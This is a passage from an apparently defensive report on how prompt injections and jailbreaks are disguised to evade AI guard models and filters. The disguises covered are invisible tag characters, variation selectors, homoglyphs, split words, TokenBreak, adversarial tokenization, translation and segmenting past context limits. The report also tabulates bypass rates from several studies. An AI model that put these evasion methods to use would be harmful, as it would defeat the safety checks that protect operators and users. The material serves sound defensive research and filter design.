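| Likely tokens | one, or a few familiar pieces | "fun", one or more for the tag space, "ding" |

A keyword rule for "funding" finds no match, because the tag space interrupts the word. Setting the rule to ignore ordinary spaces doesn't help, because a tag space, despite its name, is a format character and doesn't count as white space. Ignoring zero-width spaces, which spammers have used for years, doesn't help either. Microsoft suggests that filters may miss tag characters because they are less common in spam and developers may not have thought of them.

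A guard model may not recognize the word from its pieces. In the toy filter from the discussion of synonyms, "funding" contributed 1.6 to a total of 3.9. If the filter gives the unfamiliar pieces no weight, the total drops to 2.3, below the threshold of 3.0. Replacing "funding" with "capital" lowered the total only to 2.8 and changed the visible wording, which splitting the word does not.

That is the attacker's best case, because a real guard model might infer the word from its context, or its developers might have trained it to treat tag characters as suspicious. ActiveCampaign, the email-marketing company whose platform the phishers used, told Microsoft that its moderation system gives such messages the same verdict as the plain versions. If software removes the tag space before the tokenizer runs, the trick fails because the guard model receives the ordinary word "funding".

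The treasurer sees only "funding", and reading more carefully won't help because the added characters don't show on the screen. However, searching the email for "funding" might unexpectedly fail. Boucher and colleagues found the same problem with Google. A search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, while the same phrase with 250 invisible zero-width joiners returned none until the researchers reported the problem.

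An agent model, which is usually much larger than a guard model, has a better chance of recovering the word. It might read the tag space as an ordinary space and get "fun ding", but most capable models could probably still recognize that as "funding".

Invisible characters can be sent by text message as well as email. In a test described in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), messages containing them arrived intact by both SMS and its newer replacement, RCS, and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. The characters also tend to survive copying and pasting, so someone can pass them on without knowing it. Some software does remove them. Language Log's author noticed, for example, that WordPress appears to delete tag characters from the posts it stores.

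### Why models can read tag characters

Suppose the stranger wants to hide the word "funding" altogether and writes it in tag characters. The ordinary letter f is U+0066, and its tag version is U+E0066. The code points of the other letters move up by the same amount. The hidden word has seven code points and takes 28 bytes.

The pattern survives in the bytes. The tag versions of all lowercase letters start with the same three bytes, 243, 160 and 129, and only the last byte changes, in alphabetical order, so f ends in 166 and g in 167. Many models use byte-level tokenizers, which build tokens out of bytes. According to *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025), these include OpenAI's models since GPT-2, the Qwen models and Llama 3. Such a tokenizer can split any character outside basic English text across several tokens. A word in tag characters may therefore reach the model as the same few tokens repeated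 for each letter, each time followed by a token that identifies the letter. This is a simple substitution cipher, and language models have learned to solve many of them.

Cisco, in a post first published by Robust Intelligence (2024), credits a related explanation to the researcher Rich Harang. In this account, the tokenizer splits hidden text back into tags and original characters, and the model attends only to the characters. This works fairly well as a loose description of the bytes, but it isn't quite right about Unicode, because the tag version of f is a single code point with no ordinary f inside it.

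A model must still have learned what the pattern means. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, suggests in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* that the training data contained tag characters. That seems likely, since flag emoji appear all over the web and the Welsh one uses tags to spell a place name. But outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models, so both explanations are informed guesses.

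A model that can read hidden text doesn't necessarily follow the instructions in it. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which followed hidden instructions at most 1.1% of the time when they had no tools and no hint that the instructions were there.

### Why variation selectors usually need decoding

An attacker can also hide text in variation selectors. There are 256 of them, enough for each to stand for a different byte value. In 2025 the programmer Paul Butler described how to store any data this way after a single emoji. The hidden selectors break the Unicode Consortium's rule of one selector per character, but most software doesn't display them.

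The scheme is as compact as tag characters for English text, and it can also carry Chinese, pictures or any other data stored as bytes. But variation selectors have no letters of their own, unlike tag characters, each of which the Unicode standard links to a letter, so the scheme is only a convention between people who know about it. The ordinary text used to train models will have selectors after emoji and Chinese characters, where they affect appearance and never spell words. A model is therefore unlikely to treat a row of them as a sentence.

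Rehberger draws the same distinction in Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*. Many models directly interpret tag characters as instructions, but with other invisible characters the attacker typically has to get the model to decode them first, by explaining the code in the prompt or having the model use a tool. An explanation weakens the disguise because it must be in plain text, where the treasurer or a filter could spot it.

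Rehberger also showed that two invisible characters are enough to write a hidden message. One stands for 0 and the other for 1, and eight of them in a row represent one English letter. "Funding" would then take 56 invisible characters, compared with seven tag characters. Blocking only tags and variation selectors therefore doesn't prevent hidden messages, because nearly any two invisible characters that get through will work.

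The distinction between text that a model reads directly and text that it has to decode may also fade. Rehberger found that some models could already decode such schemes without tools, with mixed results, and expects them to improve. Decoding is easier for an agent that can run code, since it takes only a few lines. The same ability to run code that helps an agent sort the treasurer's spreadsheets can help it recover a message that a plain chatbot would have ignored.

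### How many tokens an invisible character takes

A character with no width can still add to the tokens a model has to process. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, counted how many tokens each of the 256 variation selectors takes up in the tokenizers of six models. The table gives the share of selectors at each token count.

| Tokenizer | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
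|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.39% | 5.86% | 1.56% | 92.19% |
| Llama 2 and Vicuna | 0.39% | 0% | 5.86% | 93.75% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78% | 0% | 5.47% | 93.75% |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.25% | 2.73% | 91.02% | 0% |

Most selectors take four tokens, or three with Llama 3.1. Much of this is due to UTF-8, which encodes 240 of the 256 selectors in four bytes each and the other 16 in three. The tokenizers of Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral apparently have no entry for the 240 longer ones and use one token for each byte. The only selector that takes one token in Llama 2 is probably the one that turns symbols into emoji. It is very common online, which would explain why it has its own entry in the vocabulary.

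A hundred variation selectors can therefore add around 400 tokens to a message without making it look any longer. Most of the text that a filter or agent processes may then be invisible to the treasurer.

Other invisible characters also reach the model. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a harmless use for them, in which the owner of a document adds invisible marks to find out later whether someone trained a model on it. This works only if tokenizers keep the marks, and all those tested did except the one for T5, a small model, which ignored six characters. The tokenizers handled invisible characters about as well as emoji, with about 22% of the invisible characters adding exactly one token, compared with 21% of emoji.

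### Noise that changes the answer

The model processes these tokens, so they can affect its output even when they mean nothing. Boucher and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that decides whether two sentences contradict each other. It classified "Oh, what a fool I feel!" and "I am beyond proud" as a contradiction with 99.8% confidence. Adding five zero-width spaces to the first sentence cut that confidence to 0.3%. One of the spaces split the word "fool" and the others fell between words, so the example mixes noise with word splitting.

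In their wider tests, Boucher and colleagues found that a single encoding change could make vulnerable models considerably worse, and that three changes broke most of them. The changes included invisible characters, look-alike letters, reordering and characters that delete their neighbours. The researchers could also slow models to half speed or less by choosing input that takes longer to process. An attacker could use this to run up an operator's costs without getting any forbidden answer.

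Invisible characters can also get past a model's safety training. In October 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that adding invisible variation selectors after a forbidden question jailbroke four older open models on 80% to 100% of the questions.

For this attack to work, the agent only has to understand the visible question. The selectors contain no instructions, so a decoder for hidden text would produce only gibberish. A person comparing the attack with the original question on a screen would see no difference.

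### From spam filters to language models

Spammers used invisible characters before attackers used them against AI systems. In 2018 the developers of SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, discussed what to do about zero-width characters in blackmail emails. Late that year, the security company Avanan found phishing emails that used zero-width characters inside their links to get past Microsoft's Office 365 filters, according to the paper *Fall of Giants* (April 2021). The paper describes itself as the first to study how zero-width characters affect machine-learning models, and it identifies 24 that an attacker could use against commercial text-analysis services.

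*Bad Characters* followed two months later and covered more kinds of change and more kinds of model. As a demonstration, Boucher and colleagues put 1,000 invisible characters in the paper's title. In November 2021, two of them, Boucher and Anderson, showed in *Trojan Source* how direction controls can make the code a human reviewer sees differ from the code that runs. In one Python example, the code on the screen appears to take 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100. When the program runs, the balance stays at 100, because a command that ends the function early is displayed as part of a comment. They produced working examples in twelve programming languages.

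In the attacks on text classifiers, the invisible characters disrupted the input, and in *Trojan Source* they rearranged the display. None of this work required a machine that could read the characters as language. But on 11 January 2024, Riley Goodside posted an example in which ChatGPT followed an instruction written in tag characters. The visible text was ordinary, while the hidden instruction made ChatGPT call DALL-E, an image generator, and create a picture. The result was harmless, but it showed that hidden text could make a model use a tool.

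Within days, Rehberger published a program for writing and detecting such text, and the technique became known as ASCII smuggling, after the old standard set of keyboard characters that the tags mirror. Rehberger also pointed out that models can write tag characters as well as read them, so a reply might contain hidden private information that the user unknowingly copies somewhere else. In March 2024, Robust Intelligence found little evidence that anyone except researchers had used the technique. OpenAI later fixed the behaviour that Goodside had found, as Rehberger notes in Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, and many other developers began to remove tag characters.

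Research then moved on to characters that those fixes might miss. Butler's scheme for variation selectors and Rehberger's two-character code came out in early 2025, and Gao and colleagues used the selectors as noise that October. In 2026, phishers instead used the tag characters that AI researchers had made famous to break up words in spam, the way zero-width characters were used in 2018.

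## What do look-alike letters, altered word boundaries and rearranged prompts do?

Software can delete invisible characters but not the letters of the message itself, so an attacker can change the visible text instead, as long as the agent can still read it. The treasurer might notice something odd, but the agent often reads the mail before any person opens it.

### Four ways to respell "funding"

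A homoglyph is a character that looks like another. In most fonts, the Ukrainian letter і looks the same as the Latin i, so swapping it into "funding" makes no visible difference. An attacker can also add an accent, replace a letter with a digit, or use full-width letters, which Unicode includes so that Latin text can line up with Chinese and Japanese characters. Tokenizers differ, so the last column gives only plausible results.

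| Spelling | Change in the stored text | UTF-8 bytes | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| funding | none | 7 | "funding" |
| fundіng | Cyrillic і (U+0456) instead of i (U+0069) | 8 | "fund", one or more for the і, "ng" |
| fundíng | í (U+00ED) instead of i | 8 | "fund", "í", "ng" |
| fund1ng | the digit 1 (U+0031) instead of i | 7 | "fund", "1", "ng" |
| ｆｕｎｄｉｎｇ | all seven letters, starting with U+FF46 instead of U+0066 | 21 | one or more for each letter |

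A keyword rule for "funding" misses all four altered spellings. A rule for "fund" would catch the spellings with the Cyrillic letter, the accent and the digit, because they leave "fund" intact, but it would also flag "refund" and "fundamental".

The treasurer can't tell the Cyrillic і from a Latin i, whereas "fund1ng" looks like spam. Software can undo the full-width version most easily, because Unicode treats full-width letters as variants of the ordinary ones. Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer uses a standard conversion to turn them into ordinary letters, as the security engineer Adam Chester notes in *Tokenization Confusion* (2025). The same conversion leaves the Cyrillic і unchanged, because it is a different letter.

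### Words outside the vocabulary

People who post abuse online had reasons to respell words long before AI agents existed. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) attacked seven hate-speech classifiers with changes that a simple program can make, such as swapping two letters in the middle of a word, replacing letters with digits, and adding or removing spaces. For readability, they relied on earlier findings that people easily read digits used as letters and that letters in the middle of a word matter less than those at the ends.

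Five of the classifiers worked with whole words. Such a classifier has a fixed vocabulary and replaces every word outside it with the same "unknown" symbol. If someone writes "fun ding" and neither piece is in the vocabulary, the classifier receives two unknown symbols. If someone removes every space from a sentence, the classifier receives only one, so it classifies all sentences written that way the same.

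The other two classifiers used short runs of characters, so they lost less information. For example, "fund1ng" still contains "fun" and "und". The table compares one classifier of each kind by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a classifier finds most of the hateful texts and rarely flags other texts. The "retrained" columns give the scores after the researchers added altered examples to the training data.

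| Change | Word-based | Word-based, retrained | Character-based | Character-based, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | | 0.75 | |
| Letters swapped | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Digits for letters | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Spaces added | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Spaces removed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Retraining worked best against digits, because the program always made the same replacements and the classifier could learn each new spelling. Added spaces are harder to learn because they can go in so many places. A seven-letter word can be split in six places, so adding one space to each of ten such words can produce 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations. For the character-based classifiers, Gröndahl and colleagues used a simpler remedy. They removed all spaces, both in training and before each check, which made added spaces irrelevant and lowered F1 by 0.03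 at most.

### Familiar pieces, unfamiliar word

Current models' tokenizers rarely treat a word as unknown, because they can split it into smaller pieces. But a filter can still fail to detect the word when every piece is in its vocabulary, as with the tag space inside "funding".

Wei, Liu and Erichson (2025) measured this effect in *Emoji Attack* by inserting a space in the middle of the words in 402 short offensive phrases. They ran the original and split versions through four open guard models, and the share flagged fell by 12% on average after the split. They also used a separate small model to compare each word's embedding before and after the split. The further a split moved the embedding, the less likely Llama Guard, one of Meta's guard models, was to flag the text.

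An emoji inside a word splits it as a space does, and also adds its own meaning, often a friendly one. The four guards flagged an average of 83% of 1,432 longer harmful texts in plain form, 60% when the words were split and 41% when emojis were inserted at random places in the words.

Guards of this kind often check a model's answer, which the attacker doesn't write, so the attack gets the model to put emojis into its answer. Wei and colleagues also tried having GPT-3.5 remove unnecessary symbols before the check. In one example, GPT-3.5 turned a harmful answer into a harmless sentence, which the guard approved. The user would then have received the original, harmful answer. To avoid this, the operator would have to send the user the version the guard had checked.

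### Why one added letter can be enough

HiddenLayer, a security company, found that an attacker may only need to add a letter to the front of a word to get past a filter. A spammer might write "sfunding" instead of "funding", for example. Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) explain in *The TokenBreak Attack* that the result depends on how the filter's tokenizer works.

WordPiece, the method BERT uses to split words into tokens, starts at the beginning of a word and repeatedly takes the longest matching piece in its vocabulary. If the longest match at the start of "sfunding" is "sf", that leaves "unding", so WordPiece can no longer produce the token "funding".

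Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts from small units and joins neighbouring ones in a fixed order learned from its training text. If it joins the s to the f early, it likewise produces no separate token for "funding".

A Unigram tokenizer compares different ways to cut the whole word. Each piece in its vocabulary has a probability, and the tokenizer chooses the cut with the highest product of probabilities, which is also the one with the highest sum of their logarithms. With invented values, the sums might be:

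"s" + "funding": −4 − 9 = −13

"sf" + "und" + "ing": −10 − 8 − 5 = −23

The tokenizer picks the cut that scores −13, and the filter still gets the token "funding".

HiddenLayer automated the attack and tested it on many classifiers for prompt injection, toxic language and spam (*TokenBreak*, 2025). It fooled models that used WordPiece or BPE tokenizers, but not those that used Unigram. Evans and colleagues therefore recommend filters with Unigram tokenizers. That protects against this particular attack, but Chester found that other wording changes can mislead Prompt Guard 2, which uses Unigram.

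An earlier fix may be part of the reason. Meta's official description of the model, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, says that its tokenizer resists inserted spaces and broken-up words. According to Chester, it does so by removing spaces before splitting the text, much like the 2018 remedy. But without spaces, "new sand" and "news and" are the same string, and the tokenizer can put the boundary in the wrong place. BPE tokenizers, which most open language models use, normally keep the spaces, so the agent may read the words correctly when the guard doesn't.

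There is less evidence that text altered with TokenBreak still works on the target model. Evans and colleagues describe only three cases, in which a guard model with a BPE tokenizer flagged the original prompt but did not flag the altered one. They report that the target model understood the altered text as well as the original, but neither version made it do anything harmful. A highly capable model would probably understand a word with an extra letter, though it might also be better at refusing the request.

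### The same text in different tokens

All the attacks so far change the text. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) describes one that keeps every character the same and changes only how the text is split into tokens. The Llama 3 tokenizer always splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin". A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps where a boundary could fall, so there are up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to split it. "Funding" can be split in up to 64 ways, and the tokenizer only ever uses one.

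Models can understand many nonstandard ways of cutting text into tokens. Geh and colleagues gave three open models 15 multiple-choice questions in unusual cuts, and accuracy fell only gradually as the cuts moved further from the standard one. The models' safety training carried over less well to these cuts. The researchers suggest that a model learns what unusual cuts mean during its initial training on an enormous amount of text, while safety training uses far less text and only the standard cut.

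Guard models have a similar weakness. Llama Guard missed 3% of one set of harmful requests when they were in standard tokens and 16% when they were in altered ones. It has the same tokenizer as Llama 3, the model the attackers were targeting, so a filter can fail even when it receives the same tokens as the model it protects.

But the stranger who writes to the charity can't use this attack, because the agent's software always cuts the text of an email into tokens in the standard way. To choose a different cut, an attacker has to send token numbers directly to the model. Finding a cut that works also requires the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers. Many commercial services accept only text and don't reveal those probabilities. Geh and colleagues accept that this limits the attack mostly to open models. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can often remove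 its safety training anyway, by training it further.

### Divided, translated and encoded requests

An attacker can also leave the spelling unchanged and alter the request's form or position. If the attacker splits the request across several messages or documents, a filter that checks each one separately may find nothing wrong. The agent may then read them all together, as when the charity's assistant puts a whole morning's mail into one prompt.

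Translating an attack works if the agent knows the language better than the filter does. Meta evaluated Prompt Guard 2 in eight languages, including Hindi and Thai but not Chinese, Arabic or Russian. Only the larger of its two versions builds on a multilingual model. Meta compares them by AUC, a measure of how well a model separates attacks from harmless text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In English, the larger version scores 0.998 and the smaller one 0.995. On the multilingual test, the larger one still scores 0.995, but the smaller one drops to 0.942. A charity that receives letters in several languages would have a reason to choose the larger version.

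Encoding, as in NIST's Base64 example, makes text unreadable to a filter that doesn't decode it. But a long string of random-looking letters is unusual in an email to a charity, so a filter can flag it without decoding it, although some harmless attachments and web pages also contain such strings.

### A guard that reads 512 tokens

Prompt Guard 2 can process at most 512 tokens at a time, fewer than 400 words of ordinary English. Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), lists a limit of one million tokens for a model released in September 2026. A short email from a stranger fits within the guard's limit, but a long report or a full inbox doesn't. If the operator's software cuts off the excess, the agent reads text that the guard never received.

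Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting long prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. A million tokens would take about 1,954 scans (the number is approximate because the two models count tokens differently). Meta reports that the larger guard takes 92.4 milliseconds per scan on an A100, a common data-centre chip. One chip running the scans one after another would need about three minutes, or 38 seconds with the smaller guard. Parallel scans are faster but need more hardware.

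False alarms also become more likely as documents get longer. Suppose the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and the operator blocks a document if the guard flags any segment. If the errors are independent, a harmless report of 50 segments has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ chance of being blocked, or about 40%. The operator could raise the guard's threshold to let more reports through, but the guard would then miss more attacks, including those in short emails.

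Scanning segments separately also cannot detect a meaning that depends on several of them. In *Prompt Overflow*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that malicious instructions can pass undetected for this reason, even though the main model understands them when it reads the whole prompt. Overlapping segments mainly help with sentences that would otherwise be cut in two.

### Filters that can read the disguise

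These disguises all target a filter that is usually smaller than the model it protects and that reads less of the text or reads it differently. Chester makes this point about split words, saying that a guard with 86 million parameters is unlikely to put them back together, while a much larger model reads them easily. If that is the main weakness, altered spelling should stop working against a more capable filter.

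To test this, Wei and colleagues also gave the 1,432 harmful texts to four commercial models prompted to act as LLM judges. The table shows the share of texts each filter flagged.

| Filter | Plain text | Split words | Emojis at random places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (guard model) | 81.3% | 64.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 (guard model) | 79.1% | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| ShieldLM (guard model) | 78.4% | 40.0% | 9.2% |
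| WildGuard (guard model) | 93.2% | 61.2% | 60.9% |
| GPT-3.5 (LLM judge) | 58.3% | 78.9% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 (LLM judge) | 96.2% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Gemini (LLM judge) | 91.3% | 92.2% | 92.5% |
| Claude (LLM judge) | 97.0% | 97.1% | 97.6% |

The guard models all flagged fewer texts once they were disguised, while the judges flagged at least as many. GPT-3.5 flagged far more, perhaps because the strange spelling itself looked suspicious. The extra flags would be less useful if it also flagged harmless messages with emojis.

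Size explains only part of the difference. ShieldLM builds on a model with seven billion parameters, about 80 times as many as Prompt Guard 2, but it did worst. Wei and colleagues suggest that the commercial models may have been trained on similar texts.

The judges were less reliable with answers from actual jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 with four existing kinds of jailbreak, some of which hide the request in a story or a piece of code, and had judges check the answers. When the answers contained emojis, the share that GPT-4 flagged fell from 84.1% to 77.5%, and Claude's fell from 59.2% to 47.3%. Of two reasoning models, DeepSeek flagged about 70% with or without emojis, but o3-mini's share fell from 65.4% to 56.9%.

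It isn't clear how much of this was due to the emojis. GPT-3.5 wrote new answers for the emoji version, so the judges weren't tested on the same text with and without emojis. The researchers also counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase from a set list. Some of those answers may have been useless or harmless, in which case a judge would have been right to pass them.

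The agent's ability also matters, because a disguise works only if the agent understands it and the filter doesn't. Chester expects small guards to be used mostly with smaller models that companies run themselves, and such a model may be unable to read some of the disguises that fool its guard. If the agent is highly capable, the operator could use the same model to judge messages, so that the filter would understand nearly any spelling that the agent does. This adds the cost of running a large model on every message. A judge that checks the charity's emails one at a time can still miss a request split across five of them.

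## How often do disguised attacks get past filters in tests?

In published tests, filters have let through between none and all of the disguised attacks. Hackett and colleagues found most of that range in a single 2025 study, which tried twenty disguises on six filters. In 2026, researchers testing larger filters mostly found that a smaller share of attacks got through, but they also chose different disguises and counted success differently.

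### Twenty disguises, six filters

Hackett and colleagues took 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks from public collections and disguised them in 20 ways. Twelve of the disguises change characters, for example by replacing letters with digits or homoglyphs, adding zero-width spaces, turning the text upside down, or hiding it in tag characters or emoji. The other eight replace or misspell words, using programs such as TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack.

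Azure Prompt Shield is a commercial service that returns only a verdict. The other five filters are open models: two from ProtectAI, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, one from Vijil, and Nvidia's NeMo Guard. The table shows the average share of attacks that each filter labelled harmless.

| Attacks | Filter | Plain | Character changes | Word-level changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections | Azure Prompt Shield | 41.1% | 72.0% | 62.9% |
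| | ProtectAI, first model | 61.7% | 77.3% | 95.2% |
| | ProtectAI, second model | 15.8% | 20.3% | 67.9% |
| | Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70.4% | 2.8% |
| | Vijil | 0.9% | 88.0% | 14.8% |
| Jailbreaks | Azure Prompt Shield | 10.3% | 60.2% | 13.0% |
| | ProtectAI, first model | 1.3% | 51.4% | 24.4% |
| | Prompt Guard | 0% | 73.1% | 12.7% |
| | Vijil | 0% | 91.7% | 35.6% |
| | NeMo Guard | 12.8% | 72.5% | 65.2% |

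No filter did well against both rewording and altered characters. Prompt Guard caught nearly all the reworded injections but missed 70% of those with altered characters. ProtectAI's second model did well against altered characters but poorly against rewording.

Text hidden in emoji got past every filter every time. Tag characters worked for 90% of injections and 82% of jailbreaks, and replacing letters with digits worked for 81% and 95%. Accents, homoglyphs, zero-width spaces, underlining and full-width letters had average success rates between 44% and 76%. Randomly deleting characters worked least often, for 27% of injections and 8% of jailbreaks. Only the two methods that hide text, emoji and tag characters, often got past ProtectAI's second model. They account for most of the 20.3% average success rate against it, and the other ten character changes average less than 10%.

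The word-level programs did less well on average. BERT-Attack got 58% of injections and 24% of jailbreaks through, while TextFooler got 46% of injections and 48% of jailbreaks through. Hackett and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks are harder to disguise this way because they are longer and more complex, so changing a few words has less effect.

The study's success rate includes attacks that the filter misses even without a disguise, so the column for plain attacks is needed to see how much the disguise adds. Azure let through 72.0% of injections after character changes, but it had already missed 41.1% in plain form. Even if it missed all of those again, the other 30.9 points must come from the 58.9% it had caught, so the changes got at least 52% of those past it. With word-level changes, an average of 13.0% of jailbreaks got past Azure, or about ten prompts out of 78. Azure missed eight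 in plain form, so the eight programs that made the changes gained the attacker about two prompts on average.

This correction is only approximate for injections because the plain percentages fit a larger set of 650 attacks. The researchers later removed the jailbreaks from that set, which left 476 injections. The tests included no harmless texts, so the results can't show which filter would be most useful to the charity.

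### Borrowing a word ranking

Azure's filter gives no score for ranking words by influence, so Hackett and colleagues ranked them with ProtectAI's second model, then tested the replacements on Azure. The attacker in this test could query Azure as often as necessary.

This helped seven of the eight programs with injections, and the average success rate rose from 63.8% to 70.0%. PWWS gained the most, rising from 61.3% to 71.6%. With jailbreaks, no program gained more than three prompts. The 33% improvement the study lists for TextBugger is a relative increase, from 9 prompts to 12.

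The results for injections suggest that filters from different makers rely on some of the same words. But the attacker reused only the ranking and still had to find replacements that worked on Azure. An attacker who prepared a finished text on one filter and sent it once to another might do much worse.

### When a bypass achieves nothing

The 100% bypass rate for text hidden in emoji is the least informative number in the study, because most models can't read variation selectors without decoding them. The agent may therefore miss the hidden instruction too, in which case the attack's end-to-end success rate would be zero. Tag characters have a similar bypass rate but are more dangerous, because some models can read them directly.

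Word-level changes can also spoil an attack. In one of the study's examples, BERT-Attack got a request for "sensitive" information about a patient past a filter by changing "sensitive" to "specific", which made it a different and possibly innocent request. In another, PWWS replaced "disregard" with "cut" and "demand" with "postulate". Hackett and colleagues checked whether altered prompts still worked, but they give no rates and say the question needs more rigorous measurement.

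A missed injection is more likely to be dangerous if it is plain than if it is disguised. Biswas ran injections on two small models and found that those the guard models had missed worked about as often as those they had caught. This was less true once a program rewrote the injections to get past the guard.

How much a disguise weakens an attack depends heavily on the target model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested five open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests written in Base64, in ROT13 (which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet) or without vowels. The models gave harmful answers 1.3% of the time on average, and the highest rate was 9%, for Llama 3 on requests without vowels. Even if a filter had missed every one of these requests, few would have led to harmful answers.

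*AttackEval* (2026) found the opposite with injections. Against the strongest models it tested, attacks of all kinds succeeded about 30% of the time on average, but disguised ones succeeded 76% of the time. The paper's explanation is that a capable model can decode text that its defences can't. If so, an agent's operator could make old disguises more dangerous by upgrading the model but not the filter.

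Checking the model's answer introduces a further source of error, because someone has to decide which answers count as harmful. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), fixed rules gave attack success rates of 16.8% for one Llama model and 40.8% for another. When a judge assessed the content of the answers instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%, a difference of only 1.2 percentage points.

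### Current models as judges

Most of the filters that Hackett and colleagues tested were small classifiers. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five current language models as judges, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three versions of GLM, a family of open Chinese models. They also tested JEV, a filter from TypeSafe AI. Its operator writes questions in advance, such as whether a message asks for help breaking the law, and JEV returns a probability for each possible answer instead of generating text.

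The researchers gave each judge 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. They also resubmitted requests unchanged to see how often the verdict still changed.

| Judge | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Verdicts that changed on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79% | 27% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 5.5% |
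| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 5.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 4.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 8.6% |

Li and colleagues then disguised the harmful requests and counted a bypass only when a judge passed a disguised request that it had flagged in plain form. The six judges passed between 8% and 14% of requests translated into Chinese, with no clear difference between judges. JEV passed 10% of requests in Base64, 9% with digits in place of letters, and none with homoglyphs. Each of the five language models passed at least one request with homoglyphs.

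Some of these successes may be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra flagged 79 of the plain requests, so a bypass rate of 8% would mean that about six of them got through when disguised. Astra changes 7.5% of its verdicts when given the same request again, so a few of those six might have passed without a disguise. Chance probably explains less than the whole 8%, because the 7.5% counts changes in both directions and includes harmless requests. It also includes changes from "block" to "send to a human reviewer", which the bypass rate doesn't count. JEV is so consistent that its bypass rates of 9% and 10% are much harder to attribute to chance.

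The translation test also shows how easily a study can produce a false result. In the first run, the Chinese version appeared to get past JEV 8% of the time and past the other judges 23% to 38% of the time. The researchers then found that their translation model had refused to translate 43% of the requests, so the judges had presumably been passing harmless refusals. The gap disappeared once every request was properly translated.

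The most effective attack on these requests was a sentence in ordinary English that changed what the message asked for instead of disguising the text. It got 56% of flagged requests past GPT-6 Astra and 9% past JEV. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may be right to pass the new version, because a suitable answer to it might do little harm.

### Small guards and plain injections

A low bypass rate is not very reassuring if the filter misses undisguised attacks. Li and colleagues also tested 100 undisguised injections in tool-call results, which is how the stranger's email reaches the charity's agent. JEV and the five language models each caught 95% to 98% of them, with no false alarms on 100 harmless versions.

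Llama Guard 3 caught 30% of the undisguised injections. It was trained to recognize harmful content, which an order to forward a letter may not contain. Prompt Guard 2 would have caught none at the usual threshold of 0.5, and half the injections scored 0.002 or less. After the researchers lowered the threshold until the guard flagged about 5% of harmless texts, its larger version caught 64% and the smaller one 11%.

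In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that character changes made little difference to two well-known guards. They collected 405 injections that contained digits for letters, homoglyphs or zero-width characters. ProtectAI's second model caught 90.6% of these, compared with 85.8% of all the injections in the main test. Prompt Guard 2 caught 32% of the disguised injections and 37% overall. The disguised injections weren't matched with plain versions of themselves, so small differences mean little. But the result for ProtectAI's model fits the low evasion rates that Hackett and colleagues measured for most character changes.

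Good detection came with many false alarms. ProtectAI's model flagged 22% of a set of harmless prompts that mostly discussed security or instructions to AI models. Another detector, DeBERTa-PI, caught 97% of the disguised injections but flagged 80% of the harmless prompts. Shire and Kim chose the harmless prompts to be difficult, so the false alarm rates would be lower for a charity's ordinary mail, though perhaps not for a security company's.

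### Eight disguises in Russian

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, describe a guard model with 600 million parameters for Russian and English. They trained it on disguised examples of both harmful and harmless text so that it wouldn't learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of harm. They tested it on 345 harmful and 450 harmless requests in Russian, each in plain form and in eight disguises.

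| Form of the request | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| All lower case | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Random capitals | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Symbols inserted | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Letters replaced by symbols | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Russian in Latin letters | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Typed with the wrong keyboard layout | 12.5% | 26.2% |
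| Rewritten in informal language | 30.7% | 10.7% |

The informal rewrite was the most successful disguise and the only one that changed the wording rather than the letters. It was also missing from the training data. Russian typed in the wrong keyboard layout looks like random Latin letters, and honest users produce it too when they forget to switch layouts. The guard caught most of the harmful requests in this form, but the test also included harmless texts, and the guard flagged about a quarter of those.

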